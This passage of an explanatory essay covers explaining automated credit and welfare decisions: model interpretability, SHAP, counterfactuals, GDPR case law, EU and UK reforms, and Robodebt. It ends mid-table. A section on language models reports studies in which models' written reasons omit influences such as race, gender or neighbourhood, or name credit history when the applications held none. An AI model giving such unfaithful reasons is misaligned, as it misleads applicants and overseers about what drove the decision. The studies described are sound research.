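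The main reply to Rudin is that accuracy widens access to credit. FinRegLab argues that machine learning could help lenders assess millions of people whom traditional models and data serve badly, a group that includes disproportionate numbers of Black, Hispanic and lower-income consumers. A lender that cannot tell good risks from bad among people with little credit history may refuse them all, and a clear letter explaining the refusal is poor compensation. (FinRegLab's funders for this work included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth.)

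This reply combines a claim about models with a claim about data. FinRegLab expects much of the gain to come from new sources of information, which a lender can also use in an additive model. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a compromise for these borrowers, in which the developer keeps an interpretable baseline and adds a nonlinear component. One earlier method of this kind takes the useful splits from boosted trees and adds them as terms in a logistic regression.

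The usual measure of accuracy is AUC, the percentage of defaulter and non-defaulter pairs that a model ranks correctly. The same hybrid-scoring paper uses as its baseline a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which ensembles such as random forests gained a consistent 3 to 5 points. That gain is worth having, but this research has mostly measured gains against logistic regression, which in its plain form fits a straight line for each characteristic and has no terms for pairs of characteristics. Much of the difference could disappear with an interpretable model that can fit curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* reports that explainable boosting machines are about as accurate as leading black boxes, but this is a general statement, not a result on loan applications. In the Wells Fargo simulation, monotonicity constraints did not reduce accuracy.

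Pratama and Tseng show that a gain in AUC can make little practical difference. They combined five learned models into one, using 32,581 public loan records. The combined model reached an AUC of 95.4, 1.4 points above the best single model. At the cut-off they chose, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaulters in the test data than a tuned random forest did, and it reduced the estimated cost of errors by less than 2 percent. They conclude that the choice of cut-off affects cost more than the choice of model. Both models are black boxes, so the comparison doesn't measure what a lender would lose by using an interpretable one. The data also include the loan's grade and interest rate, which already reflect somebody's assessment of the risk.

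These figures support Rudin on the last step in complexity, where a lender gains almost nothing by replacing one complex model with a more complex one. They don't show how a well-built additive model with pair terms compares with boosted trees on a given lender's applicants, but the lender has the data to find out. If it wants to use the less readable model, it seems fair to expect it to build the readable one first and show how many more good borrowers that model would have refused.

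### What lenders use instead

Lenders mostly seem to use complex models and explain the decisions afterwards. The 13 European banks in the supervisors' workshops mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) finds that tree ensembles explained with SHAP are increasingly common in research, and *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) states that financial institutions commonly adopt SHAP and LIME. Practice was more mixed in FinRegLab's interviews with lenders and vendors. Some lenders restrict the model's complexity in advance, some explain the model afterwards, and some do both. These sources don't establish how many lenders use each type of model.

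Combining post-hoc explanation methods with constrained, stable models is the most defensible approach, and the 2021 fair lending review recommends it. The review warns that retraining the same model on new data can change the reasons given to the same person. Monotonicity constraints rule out perverse reasons and leave fewer odd interactions between inputs for the attribution method to divide up.

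Stacking several models, as Pratama and Tseng did, makes decisions harder to explain. They had to run SHAP on the whole chain, from the applicant's data through all five models to the final score, because explaining one model alone would not explain the decision. SHAP and LIME shared 80 percent of their ten most important inputs but largely disagreed about the order. The researchers also worry that income raised the risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the other half. That alone is not necessarily a fault, because a high income should lower the risk and a low one should raise it. The disagreement over order is a bigger problem for a lender that must choose which four reasons to print.

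### Inputs without a name

All these methods assume that the model's inputs have names, as the inputs to a scorecard and the columns of a credit report do. But a lender with access to an applicant's bank account may hold thousands of transactions, and a neural network can compress them into, say, 64 unnamed numbers that help to predict default. The credit model then uses these numbers as inputs. FinRegLab calls such inputs "latent features" and associates them with the most complicated models, which may have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

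Suppose Shapley attribution shows that the seventeenth number, "component 17", contributed most to a refusal. Even if the calculation is perfect, nobody could check or act on that reason. Even "age of automobile", the official comments' example of a puzzling reason, refers to something everyone recognises.

An analyst might name the component "irregular income" if it tends to be high for people who are paid at irregular intervals. But that label describes a tendency across many customers, and this woman's number may be high because she moves money between two accounts of her own. The letter would then give her a false reason, and the audit tests would miss the mistake if they only changed component 17, because the component did lower her chances.

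A better method treats the compression as part of the model. The lender sorts the transactions into groups with ordinary names, such as wages, rent, overdraft fees and cash withdrawals. It replaces one group at a time with the same group from a reference applicant, recalculates the 64 numbers and runs the credit model again. This assigns the shares to groups the applicant would recognise, and the reason relates to data that the lender actually considered.

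This brings back the problem of impossible records in a severe form. If the lender replaces an applicant's rent payments with another person's, the running balance no longer matches the payments, and the record may show an overdraft fee on a day when the account was in credit. The network's training data contained no such account. The groups may also miss what mattered, which could be the timing of payments rather than their type. A lender that cannot find groups that account for most of the score gap has no principal reason to give, and should not use the model to refuse people.

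### When a language model decides

A language model can read an application as text and return a decision with well-written reasons. Mortgage lenders are moving towards AI in general. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, cite figures that put adoption at 38 percent of lenders in 2024. Most of those lenders used outside systems for tasks such as document classification, underwriting and risk scoring. The figures do not show how many let a language model make the decision.

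A language model's reasons would be the easiest to read of any model's, but they would reveal the least about the decision. The model learned to produce text that resembles what people write, so if someone asks it to justify a refusal, it produces text that looks like the justifications people usually give. Nothing in that process ensures that the text describes the calculation that led to the refusal. Having the model write out its reasoning before deciding helps somewhat, because the decision then depends partly on what it has written. But a name or a neighbourhood can still affect the decision without appearing in the text.

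Researchers can find out by changing one thing in the application and running the model again. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders in five US states had denied. Each came from an area with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The researchers made a second version of each application by replacing the area's figures with those of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar income level, leaving the applicant's own finances unchanged. Four small open models then approved or denied both versions and chose from nine standard denial reasons.

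Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where one model denied 54.7 percent of the original applications and 34.0 percent of the versions moved to a White area. The reasons also changed when a model denied both versions. These are some of the larger examples:

| Reason given | Model and area | Minority-area version | White-area version |
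|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black areas in Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic areas in New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| "Other" | Mistral-7B, Hispanic areas in New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The first row is the biggest problem for a duty to give reasons. The applications contained no information about credit history, yet the finance-trained model's output listed it as a reason for nearly half of these denials, even for White areas. A US lender that sent out that reason would be naming a factor that nobody had considered. The third row comes from a model with almost no gap in its decisions, so it would have passed an audit that checked only approval rates.

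Instructing the models to comply with ECOA made some of this worse, raising the number of comparisons in which "Other" appeared significantly more often for the minority area from 20 to 35 out of 60. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the applications lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with complete applications. They also tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a lender would more likely buy a larger one.

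Larger models' stated reasons also omit influences on their decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, reason about 2,500 synthetic loan applications and then approve or reject them. Another language model suggested details that might matter, and the researchers created pairs of applications that differed in only one of those details. They reported a detail if it significantly shifted approvals but the model cited it as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

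Five models approved women about 2 to 3 percentage points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often. Two models favoured formally written applications by 3 to 4 points. In one pair of applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and acceptable in the other. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain preferences secretly, and the tests detected 85 percent of those preferences.

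In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a starker result in hiring. They varied the race and gender signals in otherwise identical résumés and told the models not to discriminate. In one realistic setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped for 63 résumés, and its written reasoning mentioned race or gender in none of those cases. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one in the mortgage experiment, so these studies don't establish whom such systems will favour. They do show that the stated reasons can omit what changed the outcome. The models that Arcuschin, Karvonen and their co-authors tested now have successors, whose rates may differ.

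In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each financial factor would push a prediction up, down or neither way, and compared the answers with SHAP values calculated from the models' own predictions. When the models also had to give a rationale, their answers matched the SHAP values for 29 to 57 percent of factors on average, while guessing would match 33 percent. This is weaker evidence about letters, because the models were asked about factors in general, not about one person's decision.

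The study's method is more useful, because it lets a lender ignore the explanation the language model writes and calculate reasons from the model's behaviour, as with any other black box. For loan data with 21 inputs, AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 runs of the model per applicant, which is slow but possible.

That works when the application is a table, but free text has no complete list of inputs to vary. In the loan experiment, tone and fluency in English affected some models' decisions, but the researchers could discover this only because their system tested for those factors. A lender that uses a fixed table can show that it considered every scored factor when it selected the principal reasons, while one that feeds letters and documents to a language model can show only that it checked the factors it thought of.

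Putting a loan officer in charge doesn't fully solve this. Regulation B bases the required explanation on what the officer actually reviewed, and an officer who reads a persuasive recommendation may adopt its reasons in good faith. The letter would then report the officer's reasons truthfully, even if a detail it doesn't mention had produced the recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would catch such cases.

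### When a language model only writes the letter

A lender can use a language model more safely by having it only put the reasons for a decision into sentences. A conventional model makes the decision, and SHAP or a similar method calculates the reasons. The lender can then check the sentences against the calculated reasons.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Each language model received the person's data, the three factors with the largest SHAP values, and whether each factor had helped or hurt the person.

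| Language model | Direction correct, credit data | Direction correct, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

Most errors turned a factor that had helped the person into a reason for the refusal, usually because that sounded more natural. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range. As a result, only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men, received an explanation that correctly described whether the most important factor had helped or hurt them. Removing gender from the data would not have helped, since the error came from the experience figure.

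A US lender could avoid most of these mistakes by giving the language model only the factors that hurt the applicant, since only those belong in the notice. It should still check the finished text. Pratama and Tseng gave a much smaller model four factors with their directions and strict instructions, and in the case they audited, it reversed the direction of three. They conclude that a lender has to compare the text with the calculated reasons. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a second language model to extract the claims from each text. A manual check of 100 extractions found 94 fully correct, so a person still needs to check a sample of them.

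Explanations can contain errors even when the decision comes from written rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gave 20 language models the rules and the facts of refused requests, including applications for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and asked them to explain the refusals. In one case, a family had assets over the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to exclude them. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that spent them down and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

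Arunkumar collected 17,859 explanations that fully stated one true reason for a refusal that had several. In 37 percent of them, no change to the facts mentioned would have reversed the decision. The strongest models did far better, naming enough reasons to make a reversal possible in 92 to 99 percent of such refusals. Telling weaker models to list every rule that caused the refusal helped them. But if a benefits agency has written rules, its software can list every rule the applicant failed without using a language model. If the agency still wants a language model, the model can work from that list.

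## Answering a request for explanation under European law

A US lender must explain any refusal of credit, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation depends on how the organisation made the decision, but it covers jobs, phone contracts and public benefits as well as credit. An organisation that receives a request should therefore establish whether the right applies before working out what to write. It has a month to answer, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

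### Whether the right applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is solely automated, meaning made without meaningful human involvement. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right applies whether the program uses a written rule, a scorecard or a learned model, but not if a person made the decision.

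Organisations may still make such decisions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person express her view, contest the decision and have a human review it. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, are subject to tighter limits.

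Lenders used to be able to avoid the duty to explain by buying scores from another company. In one case, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a person a poor score, and a lender then refused them credit. When asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the companies receiving them made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

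The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed that gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice set no threshold, so it is less clear whether the ruling covers a score that a lender uses as one of twenty inputs. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation needs one of the three exceptions even if nobody objects.

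The other way to avoid the right is to have a person review the model's decisions. Suppose a lender's model recommends 1,000 refusals a week, and an officer spends twenty seconds on each file, reverses three refusals and confirms the rest with a click. The lender tells an applicant that it owes her no explanation of the model because a person made the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the lender is wrong, because a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the outcome and actually consider the case. But the applicant knows only what the lender tells her about the review. Unless an authority or a court examines the reviewer's work, a nominal review deprives her of the right in practice.

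Courts can disagree about whether a person made a decision, even when they examine the question. Drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2021 the district court accepted that Uber's staff had made the decisions. Two years later, the appeal court concluded that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

SCHUFA limits this tactic when an outside company supplies the score, because a click by the lender's officer doesn't change what the agency did. Its effect is less clear when the lender builds its own model. The Court was worried that nobody would be able to explain the score, but a lender with an in-house model has the information needed to explain it. This matters for credit because the 13 European banks described at the start mostly used their models to support human decisions. Whoever handles the request should check how often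 reviewers depart from the model, how long they spend on each file, what they can see besides the score, and whether they can approve someone the model would refuse.

If the review was real, the person can still obtain a copy of her data, including any score the organisation calculated about her, but these provisions give her no right to learn how the officer reached the decision. A human supervisor refused Terry Fischl for reasons that the letter did not state. The GDPR therefore gives someone in that position less protection than US law did in 1983.

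### The dispute over a right to explanation

A 1995 European directive already entitled people to know the "logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, repeats that phrase. Its Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it collects data from them or obtains it from another source. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information at any time. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding by itself.

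Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded from this that there was no right to have an individual decision explained. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), they distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it produced a particular result. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before there is a decision, so they can only require the general explanation. Article 15 uses the same words, and its reference to "envisaged" consequences also suggests information about the future. The drafting history supported their conclusion, since the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text but the negotiators left it in the recital.

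Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. A person can also make an Article 15 request after the decision, when it would be odd to answer as if the decision had not yet been made. They also doubted that explaining a system can be so neatly separated from explaining a particular decision, because someone who fully understands the system and knows its inputs can work out any particular result.

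That last argument is strongest for a scorecard. A lender that gives an applicant its table of points has described the system in general, and she can work out her own result by adding up her points. A lender that uses a learned model might give the general description that it uses boosted trees and considers income, card use and length of credit history. That description could be true and still leave her with no idea why the lender refused her. The dispute was partly about grammar, but its outcome would determine whether the 1995 duty meant anything once lenders stopped using tables.

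### The ten-euro contract

The answer came from a case that began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically and concluded that she could not be relied on to pay. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result.

The company gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information. The company gave her no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that she had already received enough.

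CK took the city to court in Vienna. The court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's answer. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

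In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU settled the old dispute over whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation. The judges used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, and found in that article "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The information is mainly meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand.

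The Court did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula is not enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

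The law firm Taylor Wessing overstates what the Court required about formulas when it introduces its summary of the case by telling organisations to provide detailed information on data and formulas. The Court rejected disclosure that does not help the person understand the decision. A lender with a scorecard might still do well to send the applicant the points she received for each item, since she can understand them.

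If the operator relied on a different credit profile from the one the company showed CK, she is entitled to see the profile the operator used. The company must also explain how it produced that profile and why it differs from the one it disclosed. An organisation therefore cannot answer a request by describing a simplified or standard version of its system.

The Luxembourg ruling came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the case then had to return to Vienna for the judges there to apply the answer. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU about the judgment, notes that the Court's interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue. Later applicants should at least not have to argue over whether the right exists.

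### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet Austria had refused to disclose more because its method was a trade secret. An Austrian statute supported the refusal by generally excluding access to personal data if access would reveal such a secret.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like this. An organisation that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see, though she should receive at least some information.

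This procedure partly addresses the worry that an organisation can choose whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. The applicant still cannot check the explanation herself, because the Court did not give her the comparison scores that the expert had recommended. But an authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, which could include the model, and could then run the audit tests described earlier. A US applicant would usually have to sue before anyone on her side could test the model. The value of the European procedure will depend on whether authorities have staff who can test a model, and whether they assign them to disputes as small as one over a €10 contract.

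### The smallest change that crosses the cut-off

The Court's suggestion about varying the data closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, proposed this method with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted an explanation that organisations could give people whether or not the law required one, without revealing how the model works internally.

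The lender searches for the record closest to the applicant's that the model would approve. If x is her record and x′ an altered one, the distance between them is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the inputs k. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical person's value lies from the middle value. Dividing by it puts euros, years and percentages on one scale, so a change counts as large if it is large compared with the usual differences between people.

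Suppose a lender's model gives a score of

80 + income in thousands of euros − k × card use in percent

where k is 0.4 for people with less than three years of credit history and 0.2 for everyone else. The lender approves scores of 90 or more. A woman who earns €28,000, uses 85 percent of her card limits and has two years of history gets 80 + 28 − 34 = 74. Suppose the typical spread is €8,000 for income, 20 percentage points for card use and four years for history.

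| What would have been different | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of history instead of two | 91 | 0.25 |
| Card use of 45% instead of 85% | 90 | 2 |
| Income of €44,000 instead of €28,000 | 90 | 2 |
| Card use of 65% and income of €36,000 | 90 | 2 |

The method picks the longer history, which is the smallest change by a wide margin, but she can only wait for that. If the lender restricts the search to things she could change sooner, the other three options tie exactly, as does every other mixture of lower card use and higher income along the same line. The tie depends on the scale. If the typical spread of incomes among the lender's customers were €16,000, the rise to €44,000 would have a distance of 1 and be the smallest of these changes.

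Every row in the table is true of the model, but the lender still has to choose a distance measure and decide which inputs may vary. These choices determine the answer in much the same way as dividing a joint effect or choosing a reference applicant, neither of which the lender has to do here. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, because different ones are useful for different purposes.

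Limiting the search to things the applicant can change may also hide discrimination, as Barocas and colleagues warned. When Wachter and colleagues tested a model that predicted law students' grades, the smallest set of changes that gave some Black students a better result included changing their race to white.

### Whether a learned model can meet the standard

A reply to the woman in the example could be short. It might contain:

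- the data used, with her values for income, card use and length of history, and where the lender obtained them
- how the lender decided, which was by turning these data into a score of 74 and refusing anyone below 90
- how the factors work, including the fact that card use counts twice as heavily for people with less than three years of history
- what would have led to approval, with the first three rows of the table in words
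- how to correct the data, comment on the decision, and have a person review it

This reply probably satisfies the judgment because it shows her which data affected the decision and how, and helps her contest the refusal. If the lender's file was wrong and her card use was really 40 percent, she can tell from the reply that the error led to the refusal, which few US notices would show her.

Counterfactuals are the easiest part of the reply for a boosted-tree model with 652 inputs, like the one in the FinRegLab study. The lender can run the model on altered records and confirm each counterfactual with a single run, however complicated the model is. The lender has to keep the version that made the decision, because the right concerns what it "actually applied" and a request may arrive after the model has been retrained.

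The lender can also list the data it used, but a list of 652 inputs is hardly concise, so it would have to group them, with the difficulties that grouping brings. The list should cover more than the inputs in the counterfactuals, because the judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The Austrian expert expected CK's data to include her date of birth, address and sex. An applicant who learns that her address counted can ask how a different one would have changed her score, even if the lender left it out of its suggestions because she couldn't easily move.

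A learned model may fall short on the description of how the factors work. In the example, one sentence covers the only interaction. With a large boosted model, the lender knows the procedure in the sense that it can run every step, but the procedure may contain no principles that a person could state briefly and truthfully. An additive model with pair terms is easier to describe in this way.

How serious this is depends on how national courts use the suggestion about varying the data. The Court of Justice of the EU wrote that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. If courts treat a few counterfactuals as a complete answer, almost any model that the lender can rerun will pass. If they also require the lender to explain the principles behind the decision, a lender with an opaque model will have trouble. The first reading seems more likely,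 because a judge can apply it and the Court clearly wanted to avoid technical detail. The person would then learn what would have changed her result, but not whether the lender had a good reason to make the result depend on it.

Some post-hoc explanations look doubtful on either reading. The reasons that LIME produces, or that a language model writes for its own decision, may not be the ones the lender applied. Shapley attribution is less doubtful, but most people would learn very little from a list of percentage shares without the comparison they are based on.

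A counterfactual can also mislead, even when it is accurate. Cheon and colleagues' boosted model would approve an applicant at 66 percent card use but not at 55. If the lender told her only that she would have been approved at 66 percent, she might reasonably infer that 55 would be better still. The Court referred to "the extent to which" different data would have changed the result, which fits a range better than a single point. A lender that tested the whole range before writing to her would find the reversal and could warn her or fix the model.

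### New rights for credit applicants, and the UK's changes

Article 18 of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023) lets a consumer request an explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. Because the article does not say "solely", the right applies however much human review the assessment received. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A recital includes the main variables in what the lender should explain, which brings the European duty close to the US duty to give principal reasons.

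A lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer if it used automated processing and inform her of her right to a human assessment. That removes another weakness of the GDPR right, which people can't use if they don't know that a machine was involved.

The directive set 20 November 2026 as the date from which member states must apply these rules. It works through national legislation, so the details and any delays vary by country. No judgment yet explains what a "clear and comprehensible" explanation requires. Courts will probably borrow from CK's case, since the purposes are so similar. The directive would probably not have helped CK herself, because a phone service paid for monthly is not normally a credit agreement, and it doesn't cover mortgages either. (For certain high-risk AI systems there is a further right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.)

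The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data. They must still tell people about such decisions, let people comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention on request.

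The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This puts the European guidelines' view of token reviews into statute. However, ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful, so they could narrow the right without another Act of Parliament.

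UK law still gives people access to information about the logic of automated decisions. But the Court of Justice decided both SCHUFA and CK's case after Brexit, so UK courts may consider them but don't have to follow them. A British applicant whose lender relied on an agency's score may have to argue the SCHUFA point afresh.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft that marks changes to the proposal, preserves the Commission's wording. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions under the three existing exceptions. It also wanted automation to count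 as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

The addition about necessity would have had the larger practical effect. A lender that could employ loan officers has difficulty showing that it needs to automate its decisions, and under the new wording it would not have had to show this. The safeguards in the article's third paragraph, on which the right to explanation largely rests, would have stayed. The change might have led to more explanations, because a lender that may lawfully automate has less reason to add a nominal human reviewer. But people would have lost the protection of the prohibition, which applies whether or not they ask for anything.

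The member states' governments, who negotiate in the Council, soon resisted and dropped the rewrite from their first compromise draft, dated 20 February 2026. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that wants the whole package rejected, welcomed the removal and called the article a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions.

The amendment came back in milder form within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, describes a text that keeps the prohibition and the form of a personal right, but also keeps the Commission's point about necessity in a recital. The next draft, the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), again gives people a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, with the same safeguards. A lender would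 still gain the clarification it most wanted.

The April note also shows governments defending technology-neutral law. The Commission had proposed a separate GDPR article allowing companies to rely on their legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop and operate AI. Several governments objected that a rule for one technology would contradict the regulation's neutrality, and the Council's presidency, which chairs the negotiations, suggested dropping the article.

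A less noticed part of the package could affect requests for explanation more directly. The Commission proposed letting organisations charge for an access request, or refuse it, if the person was abusing the right for "purposes other than the protection of their data". A refused loan applicant usually wants an explanation so that she can get the loan, and a lender could have called that a different purpose, even though the Court regards contesting the decision as the main reason for the right. The Council's drafts instead require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. But the May version lists requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example of abuse, and a lender facing a lawsuit might try to rely on that.

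The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes its main GDPR changes, including those on personal data and AI training, but does not list automated decisions among them. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament adopts its own position. It had not done so by late October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Until the two sides agree on a text, organisations must answer requests under Article 22 as it stood when CK asked about her score.

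## Welfare debts raised by simple rules: Robodebt and Michigan

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government wrongly claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people using a simple rule, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The government took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year, and demanded back any benefits that someone with that steady income could not have received. Michigan used a similar method from 2013 to 2015 to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Neither system contained a learned model, whereas in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal a learned risk score helped to choose families for investigation. Because the logic of the Australian and Michigan systems was simple, it is easier to see how much of the harm a better explanation could have prevented.

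### How averaging created a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings, which recipients report every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office has less detailed figures because employers report only the total they paid each person over a longer period, often the whole tax year.

Officials had compared the two sets of records for years. Glenn (2017), who investigated complaints about federal agencies as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison had turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the riskiest 20,000. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could average the tax figure only after trying everything else. Under Robodebt, the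 Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, stopped asking employers and made averaging the standard way to fill any gap. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

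| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

The apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights is A$5,850, and a 10 percent recovery fee could raise it to A$6,435, but she owes nothing. The tax figure and the division are correct, but a yearly total does not show what she earned in any particular fortnight.

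Averaging can also err in a person's favour. Someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should receive A$450 and then A$500. Averaging treats her as earning A$100 in each fortnight, which would entitle her to the full A$500 both times. Glenn asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it said it had not modelled this.

The system spread the earnings over whatever period the employer had reported, so it did not always divide by 26. The woman in the example would have had no debt if her employer had given the correct leaving date instead of reporting the whole year. But correct dates don't help people whose hours change from week to week. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the later inquiry, pointed out on the policy site Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic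 year don't coincide.

The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt began. In an internal analysis from 2014, just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). The averaged amounts were nearly always wrong, though some people may still have owed money.

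### What people learned from the letters

The first letter told people that their tax records did not match what they had reported to Centrelink. It enclosed the tax figures and gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" or update their income. If they did not, the department would use the enclosed figures, which might result in a debt.

Until January 2017 the letter did not explain that the department would spread the earnings evenly, or that this could inflate the debt. It also didn't give the phone number of the team handling these reviews or tell people they could ask for more time. The earliest version warned of the recovery fee without mentioning that people with a reasonable excuse did not have to pay it.

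The request to "confirm" the figures caught people out. Mr S, a security guard whose shifts varied, saw that the yearly total was right and confirmed it. The system then averaged his earnings and produced a debt of A$3,777.43. He was one of several people whose complaints Glenn investigated:

| Person | First debt | Debt after review | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
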